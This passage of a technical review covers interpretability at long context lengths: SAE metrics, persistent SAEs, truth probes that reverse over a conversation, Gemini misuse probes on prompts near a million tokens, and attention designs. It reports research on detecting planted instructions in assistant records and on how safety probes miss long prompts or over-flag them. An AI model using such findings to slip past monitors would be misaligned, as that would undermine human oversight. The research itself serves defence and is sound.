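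This is a small loss for an eightfold increase in length. The loss reportedly levels off at around 8,192 tokens, but the test also ends there, so it can't show what happens in longer texts. The documents come from a different collection from the training texts, which may account for some of the extra error. The tests on long texts measured only the error and the number of active features, not how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 16 times as many tokens as the longest text tested, so the same test could use much longer texts without a new model.

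### How massive activations distort the score

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of the activations' variance that it explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this score can be very misleading because of massive activations, the enormous coordinates that usually occur at sink tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, these coordinates cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

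If *w* is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − *w*) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%, so everything else the model represents at that layer makes up 0.112% of the variance. The SAE misses 33% of that remainder, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so its reported score is 99.96%.

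The distortion also changes with the length of the text. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for the small model Pythia-160M on inputs of three lengths:

| Tokens per input | Variance along the dominant direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The SAE scores five times worse on the usual metric as inputs grow from 128 to 2,049 tokens, but it gets slightly better outside the dominant direction.

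The likely reason is that each input contains only a few sink tokens, whatever its length, so their share of the variance shrinks as the input gets longer. Consistent with this, the ratio of variance along the dominant direction to all other variance falls from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49, close to a fourfold drop each time the input becomes four times longer. If the pattern continued to a million tokens, the dominant direction would hold about 0.1% of the variance, and the usual score would measure ordinary content. This is an extrapolation, since Pythia-160M's context window is about 2,000 tokens.

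Another of their comparisons involved a much smaller increase in length. Raising the limit on each text from 128 to 512 tokens increased the average length only from 77 tokens to 102, because most of the texts were short. The dominant direction's share in the same model fell only from 92.4% to 91.1%. In the table above, the longer inputs were about four times as long as the shorter ones, so the two results may not conflict.

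Massive activations probably don't explain the 12% increase in Llama Scope's error. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the start-of-text token, which isn't among the last 1,024 tokens of a document. Delisle and Tan also found that Llama Scope's error outside the dominant direction is only 2% to 6% higher than its total error. Massive activations can distort the total error more in other published SAEs. The error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the total in Gemma Scope 2, and about 99 times the total in Qwen Scope unless one first removes the tokens with extreme activations.

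### Which features look important

The same problem affects how researchers choose features to study. A common method is to remove each feature in turn and keep those whose removal hurts the model's predictions most. If these features reflect something real in the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should also find them. But in the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in the second SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

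This happens because an SAE can build one very large vector in many ways. For example, it can add two features that each point partly along the dominant direction and partly to the side, with the sideways parts opposite so that they cancel. A second SAE may use a different pair. If a researcher removes one feature, the other's sideways part no longer cancels, and the model's predictions get much worse. The removed feature then looks important, although it means nothing by itself.

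Delisle and Tan fix this by subtracting the dominant component from each activation before training the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error on ordinary content also fell in every model tested, by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the others. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking the features that point noticeably along the dominant direction.

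Longer inputs might reduce this problem too. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token's prediction when ranking the features raised the share that recur from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining. That prediction is one of 128 in a 128-token text but one of a million in a million-token text, where it would hardly affect the ranking. Nobody has checked this on long inputs, and longer inputs would help less in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where massive activations also dominate after the first token.

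### Features with their own timescales

A standard SAE treats each token separately, which is awkward for long inputs because much of what matters at a given token came from earlier text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether activations still point in an ordinary feature's direction after the token that activates it. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, they partly did. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so some of it comes from the continuity of the text. How long it lasted varied widely between features.

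They then built an SAE that gives each feature a memory. If *a_j*(*t*) is the strength that the encoder gives feature *j* at token *t*, the decoder uses

*h_j*(*t*) = λ_*j* *h_j*(*t* − 1) + (1 − λ_*j*) *a_j*(*t*)

Each feature *j* has its own λ_*j*, a number between 0 and 0.999 learned during training. A feature's strength halves in about seven tokens when λ_*j* is 0.9, and in about 690 when it is 0.999.

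Most features were fast. On average, the SAE reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. It explained 93% of the variance in Pythia, compared with 94% for the best standard SAE, and 73% in Gemma, the same as the best standard SAE. The slowest features carried the broader context. In texts spliced together from exam questions in different subjects, a classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features the researchers selected using the subject labels.

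In another test, Luo and colleagues ran records of an AI assistant's work through Gemma-2-2B. Some records contained a passage with an instruction that an outsider had planted and the assistant had not carried out. They trained a probe to detect such instructions at the end of the passage, then applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining. With fast features or a standard SAE, the probe's accuracy was highest at the end of the passage and fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

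The memory is in the SAE, though, not in the language model. A slow feature can still be active 350 tokens later simply because the SAE's formula carried it forward, even if no trace remains in the model's activations. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes partly from this carry-over and partly from the model's activations switching the same features on again. They also found that adding the slow features' directions to Gemma's activations made it more likely to answer that the text contained a planted instruction. This shows that the model responds to these directions, but not that it had kept the information itself. Running the probe with the SAE's memory reset after the passage would separate what the SAE carried forward from what the model's activations still contain.

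These features also can't yet be called long-range. Training used sequences of 256 tokens, and even with λ at its maximum, less than 1% of a feature's strength remains after 5,000 tokens unless something activates it again. A feature would have to decay hundreds of times more slowly to describe what persists over 500,000 tokens.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

An SAE can reconstruct an activation well even if its labels no longer describe what its features represent. The best evidence that this can happen comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones, then followed it through a series of conversations.

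Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". At the answer token, they read the residual stream and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. They then measured how well the probe separated the answers to other questions:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

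If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the probe usually scores the false answer above the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues started with a prompt of fewer than 80 words that declares an "opposite day" and gives two examples of reversed answers. By the end of the prompt, the probe's margin between true and false answers was negative, and the same thing happened to a direction for ethical and unethical answers. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So for the remaining experiments, they also trained the probe on opposite-day questions, which forced it to find a direction that still separated true from false answers there.

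Even this direction reversed in two longer conversations. In one, a published discussion, an AI model comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. Other systems had produced the model's side of both conversations, and the researchers gave Gemma the transcripts as if it had taken part. By the end, the probe scored false answers above true ones on questions about the conversation's topic, while its readings on basic science questions stayed mostly correct. The researchers got much the same result when they held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself.

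The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra result is the clearer of the first two, because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but Lampinen and colleagues couldn't use that model to test the conversations, because it answered the questions about consciousness at about chance level even without a conversation. The evidence for reversals in ordinary conversation therefore comes from a single family of models.

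Alternatively, the direction may have kept the same meaning throughout, something like "what this speaker would assert", which matches the truth until the speaker starts asserting false things. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the model's representations fit the role it is playing. Either way, the label "true" is unreliable, and a researcher who tested the direction only on isolated questions could not tell.

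Interventions can go wrong for the same reason. The researchers found a second direction, at the token just before the answer. Adding it to the activations made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. It still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

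### Content matters more than length

Length alone does not explain these reversals. Opposite day caused one in under 80 words. The basic science questions asked after the conversations followed exactly as much text as the questions about the topic, but the direction still worked on them. In a scripted argument between two AI models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed, although the text only got longer. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly undid the reversal.

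Fiction had much less effect. The researchers asked another model for a ten-page science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and adding it hardly moved the direction. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation on the same subject. The effect seems to depend on whether the text shows the model itself making the claims.

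Length could still matter indirectly. An assistant has many chances to change roles over a million-token record of its work, and any change might reverse a direction for some topics. Lampinen and colleagues don't report the lengths of their conversations in tokens, and they didn't test long neutral texts. An obvious next experiment would put 100,000 tokens of unrelated material before the same questions. If the margin stayed positive, researchers could focus more on the text's content than on its length.

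### Gemini probes on 900,000-token prompts

Probes used as classifiers have been tested on prompts of close to a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts are mostly computer code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

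A probe has to turn the activations of all the tokens into one score, and the researchers compared several ways of doing so. The simplest averages the tokens' scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights from a softmax. Others take the highest token score in the prompt, or the highest average over any short window of tokens. A miss is a prompt the probe should have flagged but didn't, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that it flagged. Unless marked otherwise in the table, the probes' training data included no long prompts.

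| How the probe combines tokens | Misses, short prompts | Misses, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token (trained as an attention probe) | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest single token (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
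| Highest 10-token window, with attention inside it | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The attention probe did well on short prompts but missed nearly nine in ten of the long prompts it should have detected. Training it on long prompts fixed this but multiplied the training cost by 22. The activations for long prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. The window probe was almost as accurate without any long training data. The percentages suggest that the test included a little over 200 long prompts to detect, so the difference between the two probes' miss rates, 3.0% and 1.3%, is about four prompts.

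Kramár and colleagues also used language models to classify each prompt from its full text. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long prompts and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%, so the window probe did better than either on these prompts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Why an average misses and a maximum raises false alarms

Suppose that 100 tokens of a prompt contain the request, and that each of them scores 10. Every other token scores −0.1, and the probe flags the prompt if the final score is above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is

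(100 × 10 − 900 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.91

and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 0.1) / 900,000 = −0.10

and the probe misses it. The request scores exactly the same as before, but there is now far more harmless text to outweigh it.

An attention probe can give the relevant tokens more weight, but softmax dilutes that weight on long inputs, as it does in the model's own attention heads. If each of the 100 relevant tokens gets 148 times as much weight as each irrelevant token (a lead of 5 in raw score), together they get 94% of the weight in the short prompt and 1.6% in the long one.

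Some of these misses may come from the probes' thresholds rather than their scores. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, which suggests that its threshold was too high for that length. A lower threshold for long prompts might have caught many of the missed ones, but Kramár and colleagues don't report testing one.

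Taking the highest score avoids dilution completely, because extra text can never lower a maximum. But it can raise one. If each harmless token has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a probe wrongly flags one token in a million, it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% for the longer prompts, the probe could wrongly flag only about one token in 90 million.

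In practice, a probe's mistakes on different parts of a prompt are not independent. The attention-trained probe that uses only the highest-scoring token wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts. If those prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and every 1,000 tokens of a long prompt carried the same independent risk, the probe would have flagged nearly all the long harmless prompts instead of 44%. Accidental high scores probably cluster in certain kinds of text, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

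Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum prevents many of these false alarms. In the example, a window inside the request still averages 10, while a window with one stray token at 10 and nine at −0.1 averages 0.91. A threshold of 5 would separate them in a prompt of any length. The actual probe uses a weighted average, so a stray token with a large weight can still cause a false alarm. The window must also be long enough. The moving average in the table gives about 94% of its weight to the latest four tokens, and its false-alarm rate on long prompts was 13.6%, compared with 1.2% for the ten-token window.

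### What the probes reveal about directions

The averaging probe and the moving-average probe both learn a single direction from short prompts by averaging over all the tokens. They differ only in how they combine the scores at test time and in the threshold they use. The averaging probe missed 99.1% of the long prompts, while the moving-average probe missed 1.7%. A direction learned on short prompts must therefore still pick out the right tokens in prompts of about 900,000 tokens, but the plain average hides them.

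This is the most encouraging result for features and probes at such lengths. It fits what Lampinen and colleagues found. Long stretches of code don't show the model taking on a new role, so there is little reason to expect the direction to reverse.

The result still covers only one property in one model, and that property is fairly easy to read because the request is in one place and can be identified from its own words. Detecting a contradiction between two contract clauses 500,000 tokens apart would be a much harder test. No ten-token window contains both clauses, so a probe could succeed only if the model's attention heads had already moved information about the first clause to the second.

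## Attention designs in models sold with million-token windows

Applying a finding from a short prompt in an open model to a million-token prompt in a commercial one means generalizing across both prompt length and model. Most of the experiments described so far used models such as Llama-3.1-8B, in which every head can attend to every earlier token. In several models with million-token windows, not every head can, so a retrieval head found in Llama may have no counterpart that can attend as far back.

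The main reason for these attention designs is the memory that stored keys and values take up. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 93 layers with 96 heads each. If every head stored its own keys and values, a million tokens would take about 4.5 terabytes, based on the per-token figure in *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, which is software for running models. Compressed storage in every layer would cut this to about 105 gigabytes on one GPU. K3 actually needs about 27 gigabytes, because only 24 of its layers store anything for each token.

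Hugging Face's model card, *Kimi K3*, confirms that the model has 24 global layers, which attend to the whole input, and 69 linear-attention layers, which have a fixed-size memory. SemiAnalysis quotes the configuration file, in which every fourth layer up to the 92nd is global, as is the 93rd. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the change Moonshot made in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its designs in the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (both 2026).

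| Model | Layers with access to the whole input | What a head in them can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | Every token |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 of 93 | Up to 2,048 selected tokens |
| DeepSeek V4 | Two alternating kinds | Selected entries that each combine several tokens, or all of a shorter list of entries that each combine many more |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 of 40 | 512 selected entries and the most recent tokens |

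### Layers that see only nearby text

The simplest way to save memory is to let a layer attend only to the latest tokens, known as a local window. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that five of every six layers in Google's open model Gemma 3 use a local window of 1,024 tokens, and that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also use local windows. The two DeepSeek models combine a local window with global attention in the same layer, except in the first two layers of V4.1 Flash, which use only the local window.

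On a 300-token prompt, a window of 1,024 tokens covers everything, so a local layer behaves like a global one. If the matching head of an induction circuit were in one of Gemma 3's local layers, it could work on the short prompt but would fail once the earlier occurrence of the token was more than 1,024 tokens back. The previous-token head could work in a local layer at any input length. A researcher can therefore rule out some heads before testing them on long inputs by checking which kind of layer they are in.

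Information can also travel further than one window if one layer copies a fact 1,000 tokens forward and the next layer copies it from there, but crossing a million tokens this way would take almost 1,000 layers. Even short chains of copying may matter little. Rebuilding the keys and values of V4.1 Flash's local windows exactly requires reprocessing as many windows of recent text as the model has layers, but DeepSeek reprocessed just one window and reports a negligible loss of performance. V4.1 Flash can fetch distant text through its global attention, though, so a model with fewer global layers might depend more on these chains.

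### A separate component that chooses the keys

In some global layers, a small component called an indexer decides which parts of the input the heads can attend to. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the process for one of its two kinds of layer:

1. The layer combines the keys and values of every few tokens into one entry, using learned weights. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each draws on twice as many tokens.
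2. The indexer gives each entry a score, using small queries and keys of its own.
3. The layer keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores.
4. Every head in the layer attends to those entries and to the most recent tokens, which stay uncompressed.

The indexer's score for entry *s* is

*w*_1 max(0, *q*_1 · *k_s*) + *w*_2 max(0, *q*_2 · *k_s*) + …

Each *q* is one of the indexer's queries for the current token, *k_s* is its key for the entry, and the weights *w* also depend on the current token.

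The indexer searches the whole input, and the retrieval head selects only from what the indexer has found. Ablating the head would still stop the model from copying the needle, so researchers running the usual experiment would mistakenly attribute the indexer's search to the head.

K3.1 Pro's indexer selects up to 2,048 tokens, so on a 300-token prompt it selects everything and its ranking has no effect. The ranking matters only when the input exceeds 2,048 tokens, and at a million tokens the indexer excludes 99.8% of them. A circuit mapped at 300 tokens will therefore omit the indexer, which may be the component that matters most at a million.

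Selection also affects how thinly attention is spread. In the earlier worked example, the right key scored 10 higher than every rival and got 2% of the weight among a million tokens. Among 2,048 tokens, it would get 91%. However, the indexer keeps the tokens it scores highest, which probably include the closest rivals. If the right key scored only 3 higher than the other 2,047, it would get 1%. Selection should therefore help a lot when the other tokens are neutral filler, and much less when they include competing statements.

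Selecting tokens with an indexer also creates a kind of failure that ordinary attention doesn't have. A head with full attention gives every token at least a little weight, which a method such as DySCO can raise. If the indexer leaves a token out, the token's weight is zero, and raising the head's scores can't change that. A needle test on such a model should record whether the indexer selected the needle. If it didn't, the experimenter could add the needle to the selection by hand and check whether the model then answers correctly.

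In V4.1 Flash, some layers reuse both the stored entries and the selection of an earlier layer, so their attention differs only in the queries. If the indexer misses the needle, the heads in all those layers miss it too, so having many retrieval heads gives less protection than it would if each layer made its own selection. In the upper half of the model, the first indexer picks a pool of candidates (16,384 positions in DeepSeek's example), and later indexers can choose only from that pool. A lookup that depends on the result of an earlier lookup could need a passage outside the pool. The model picks a new pool for each token, so writing out the intermediate result would give it another chance to find the passage.

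### Activations that the model never computes

Another change in V4.1 Flash affects probes as much as heads. In an ordinary model, a head in layer 35 reads keys and values that the layers below it compute at earlier tokens. In V4.1 Flash, the upper 20 layers all take their global keys and values from the output of layer 20. While the model reads a prompt, most tokens therefore skip the upper half, which saves nearly half the computation.

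A probe trained on layer 30 would have no activation to read at token 500,000 of a long prompt. A researcher could make the software compute one, but the model wouldn't normally use it. An ordinary model might also bind two distant facts together in its upper layers as it reads, whereas V4.1 Flash has to do this in its lower 20 layers or when it reaches the end of the prompt.

### Do longer inputs tolerate sparser attention?

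If heads need only a small part of a long input, restricting attention to selected keys may reduce accuracy only slightly. Nawrot and colleagues tested this by applying six selection methods to models not trained to use them. The models, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from finding one answer to tracing chains of facts through a story.

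Loss here is the share of its full-attention score that a model loses when it uses only some of the query-key pairs. With attention limited to a twentieth of the usual pairs, the loss shrank as inputs grew. The last column below converts the share of pairs needed to keep the loss at about 20% into tokens.

| Input length | Loss with 1/20 of the pairs | Share needed for a loss of about 20% | The same share in tokens |
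|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 33% | 1/10 | 1,600 |
| 32,000 | 26% | 1/15 | 2,100 |
| 64,000 | 20% | 1/20 | 3,200 |

With longer inputs, a model can attend to a smaller share of the tokens, but the total number it needs still grows, doubling as the length quadruples. If that rate continued, a million-token input would need about 13,000 tokens, several times K3.1 Pro's limit of 2,048. Extrapolating so far is risky, and learned indexers should choose tokens better than methods added after training. But a model with a fixed limit could still do well at 64,000 tokens and much worse at a million.

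The falling loss may also come partly from averaging across tasks. Models tend to fail hard tasks on long inputs even with full attention, and scores that are already low can't drop much further. The average loss at 64,000 tokens would then depend mostly on the easier tasks, which tolerate selection best. Nawrot and colleagues note that low scores with full attention limited what they could learn at 128,000 tokens, where Gemma scored close to zero.

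The differences between tasks matter at least as much as the trend. Models could answer a single question about one document using a twentieth of the pairs with hardly any loss. On tasks with several questions, performance fell substantially when models used a fifth to a tenth of the pairs. Some methods already reduced performance at a half to a third when the model had to combine scattered facts or go through the whole text. Selecting pairs could therefore preserve the mechanism a model uses to pass a needle test while damaging the one it uses to count records in a ledger.

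### Heads that share keys and values

Most large models now also save memory by letting heads share keys and values. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Every head can still attend to any token, so the sharing mainly affects how researchers find circuits.

The May 2026 study *Architecture, Not Scale*, introduced earlier, concludes that this sharing concentrates circuits in one or two heads. It counts how many ablations it takes, starting with the most damaging, to remove 80% of a model's ability. The detailed results are less tidy than that conclusion:

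| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received an object | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that this model knows | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen, the family that shares keys and values, needs fewer ablations than Pythia on every task, although Pythia also needs only two or three on the first task. Induction in the two larger Qwen models takes six ablations rather than one or two.

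Part of the difference may come from the ablation method, which sets values to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each set of values, so one ablation could silence all seven. Six ablations could silence up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Counting the silenced query heads in both families would show how much of the gap remains.

The location of Qwen's most important head is also suspicious. For both names and facts, it is in the first layer of the two larger models. Heads in that layer receive only the tokens' initial vectors, so they can hardly identify who gave what to whom. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing one of its heads may damage the model in general. Ablating a middle-layer head did no harm, but a better control would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text without the first-layer head.

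The evidence that Qwen's circuits stay the same as difficulty changes is also weaker than it looks. The easier facts are those that every model in a family knows. For the two larger Qwen models, they make up 70% to 77% of the facts that each model knows, so the easy and hard sets are largely the same. For the two larger Pythia models, the overlap is 24% to 32%, so a shift could show up much more easily in Pythia. The families also differ in training data and methods, as acknowledged in the study.

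Models with million-token windows share keys and values across heads even more. In K3's global layers, all 96 heads build their keys and values from one stored vector of 512 numbers per token. In DeepSeek V4, all heads in a layer use the same entries, and each entry serves as both key and value. This complicates activation patching, because an experimenter can normally replace a value to change what a head copies without changing where it attends, but replacing an entry in V4 changes both. Changing only one would require giving the model a key and a value that don't match, which never happens in normal use.

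V4's heads also copy groups of tokens instead of single ones. The copying score used to find retrieval heads depends on attention to one exact token, but each compressed entry represents several. A researcher would have to score the head on whether it chooses the right entry, then test separately whether it extracts the right word.

### Global layers without position encoding

K3 has no rotary encoding in any layer. Its configuration file still lists 64 rotary coordinates, as SemiAnalysis shows, but a setting turns the rotation off in the global layers. SGLang and Raschka confirm that the model doesn't use rotary encoding. Raschka also describes a related trend in other models, which keep rotation in local layers and drop it in global ones.

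K3 gets position information from its linear-attention layers, whose memory fades a little with each token. Earlier tokens have faded more, and the model can use this difference to determine their order. *FG²-GDN* (2026) uses the same arrangement in small research models, with the linear layers as the only source of position information.

This should make findings about content-matching heads much easier to transfer, because the score for a given query and key is the same whether they are 50 or 500,000 tokens apart. Long inputs introduce no new rotation angles, so researchers don't have to stretch the encoding with YaRN or check how that affected the heads. The remaining danger is dilution, because K3's global heads still divide their attention among all million tokens.

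Without rotation, a global head gives identical keys the same score whether they are near or far, unless other layers have written position information into the vectors. This makes it harder for a head to attend a fixed number of tokens back. Suppose a case file gives an old address on page 3 and a new one on page 900. The head needs position information from the linear layers to favor the new address, so an explanation of how K3 handles updated facts probably has to include more than attention heads.

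DeepSeek V4 keeps rotary position encoding, but applies it only to the last 64 coordinates of its queries and key-value entries. Because each entry serves as both key and value, the rotation affects what a head copies as well as where it attends. V4 then rotates the head's output back by the current token's position, so the output depends on how far back the entry is. A head that copies the same entry from 50 tokens back and from 500,000 tokens back therefore adds slightly different vectors to the residual stream, whereas in Llama the copied value is the same at every distance.

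### Where retrieval can happen in a model with fixed-size memory

A linear-attention head keeps one fixed-size grid of numbers, which it updates at every token, instead of storing a key and value for each token. In K3, the grid is 128 by 128 and can hold at most 128 associations without overlap. Once it holds more, reading one association also returns parts of others. In SGLang's example, two keys are 60 degrees apart, and looking up the first returns its value plus half of the second's.

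A layer like this can keep a running summary of a million tokens, but it can't reliably return an arbitrary sentence from the middle. *Chimera* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that reaches a similar conclusion, that linear attention tracks changing states while full attention recalls details. Exact retrieval over long distances in K3 should therefore depend on the 24 global layers, which narrows the search for retrieval heads to 2,304 of the model's 8,928 heads.

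Results from short prompts could mislead here as well. If a 300-token prompt contains only a few facts, the linear layers might store everything needed to answer the question. A researcher could find a real mechanism in those layers that stops working when their memory fills up. Asking about the same facts after 300 tokens and after 300,000, and ablating the global layers each time, would show where the model switches from relying on the linear layers to relying on the global ones.

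Some designs have no layer that can attend directly to the whole input. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes two designs that combine linear layers with either a few full-attention layers, as in K3, or only local-window attention. The second design keeps memory use constant at any input length, but a model built this way can't have a long-range retrieval head.

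### What is known about the proprietary models

OpenAI and Google have released open models whose local attention windows are public, but GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon may use different designs from those open models. The design of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is even harder to infer. All three have context windows of about a million tokens, but so does every model in the table above, so window size doesn't identify the design. The technical reports on Kimi and DeepSeek don't describe attention in these proprietary models, and they aren't evidence of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed elsewhere.

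To apply a finding about attention heads to one of these models, a researcher would need to know which layers can attend to the whole input, whether an indexer limits which tokens those layers attend to, and how they encode position. Probing requires less of this information because probes only read activations. But normally only a company's own researchers have access to its models' activations, as Google's did for the Gemini probes.

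A model with a million-token window also may not receive inputs that long. Kimi (2026), the product site for Moonshot's models, describes a web research test in which the developers shortened the accumulated text whenever it reached 300,000 tokens, a strategy taken from Anthropic's model cards. K3 scored 91.2 with this limit and 90.4 with its full million-token window. For an agent limited in this way, findings at 300,000 tokens may matter more than findings at a million.

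## Tracing circuits through long inputs

To explain an answer that a model gives after reading 300,000 tokens, a researcher has to trace the information from the passage that contains it, through the attention heads and MLPs that process it, to the answer. The tools that do this on short prompts need too much memory, computing time and human effort at that length. Newer tools need less of all three because they examine only a small part of what the model does, but this makes it harder for researchers to know whether they have found the explanation.

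### Memory, repeated runs and reading time

At 100,000 tokens, one head's attention grid has 10 billion weights, which take up the 20 gigabytes mentioned earlier at two bytes each. Gemma 3 4B, the example that Rosser and colleagues use, has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so its 272 grids take 5.4 terabytes. (They give 3.84 terabytes without explanation. That is the figure for 192 grids and is probably a slip.) A million tokens would take 100 times as much, or 544 terabytes.

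Storing only the nonempty parts of each grid would take much less memory. Half of each grid is empty because tokens can't attend to later ones, and in five of every six Gemma 3 layers, tokens attend only to the latest 1,024. That still leaves 40 to 50 terabytes at a million tokens, or hundreds of GPUs' worth of memory.

Many questions don't require the whole grid, though. To see where the heads attend as the model writes one word of its answer, a researcher needs only the last row of each grid. For 272 heads at a million tokens, those rows take up about half a gigabyte in total. The full grid matters when information moves from the needle to a later token and from there to the answer.

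Patching takes a lot of computing time. Testing each of the 272 heads separately at each token takes 27,200 runs on a 100-token prompt and 272 million runs on a million-token prompt, each on an input 10,000 times longer. Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients to estimate each patch's effect, but it is less accurate.

Grouping tokens would help further. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that existing circuit-finding methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position. It divides each prompt into spans that play the same role in every example, and scores components separately for each span. The examples can then differ in length, which makes it easier to compare prompts that don't line up token by token. In a needle test, the spans might be the needle, the filler before it, the filler after it and the question, so a researcher would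 have four spans to test instead of a million tokens.

Someone then has to interpret the result. When Anthropic introduced the circuit-tracing method described below, it estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. It said prompts of thousands of words would require better methods and perhaps help from AI. If the work grew in proportion to length, three hours for 50 words would become 42,000 hours for 700,000 words, or about 20 years of full-time work. Most of a long input is irrelevant to any one answer, so the work should take far less time, but only if a tool can first find the relevant part.

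### How Stream searches for important links

Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to find that part without ever storing a full grid. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks. A block of 32 tokens is roughly a sentence, and one of 128 is roughly a paragraph.
2. For each block of queries, split the keys into *k* equal stretches.
3. Cut every stretch in half, score the halves, and keep the best *k* of the 2*k*.
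4. Repeat until each remaining stretch is a single block. These *k* blocks form a mask, and the query block can attend to nothing else.
5. Run the model with the masks in place and check whether it still produces at least two of its original output tokens in a row. Use a binary search to find the smallest *k* that passes.

Stream is based on HiP, an earlier method for speeding up attention. Rosser and colleagues leave the first three layers unpruned, as HiP's developers advise, because attention there is much less concentrated. Each round halves the number of candidates, so the 31,250 blocks of a million-token input would take only about 15 rounds.

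Stream is fast partly because, in step 3, it scores each half using only the highest query-key match in its first block. With a million tokens and *k* = 6, the first round would compare 12 halves of about 2,600 blocks each by scoring one block from each. This works if neighbouring blocks have similar scores, but the needle in a needle test is deliberately unlike the text around it. The smallest *k* that passes therefore depends on how hard the needle is for Stream to find, as well as on how many links the model needs.

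Memory also grows linearly with length only if *k* stays fixed. At 20,000 tokens, Stream pruned 96% of the links, leaving about 8 million per head. If 4% of the links were also needed at a million tokens, each head would keep 20 billion.

### What Stream found

In the needle tests, Rosser and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B and pruned 90% to 96% of the links. The path to the needle was still visible in the attention maps they show, which come from the head whose attention was most concentrated on a few blocks.

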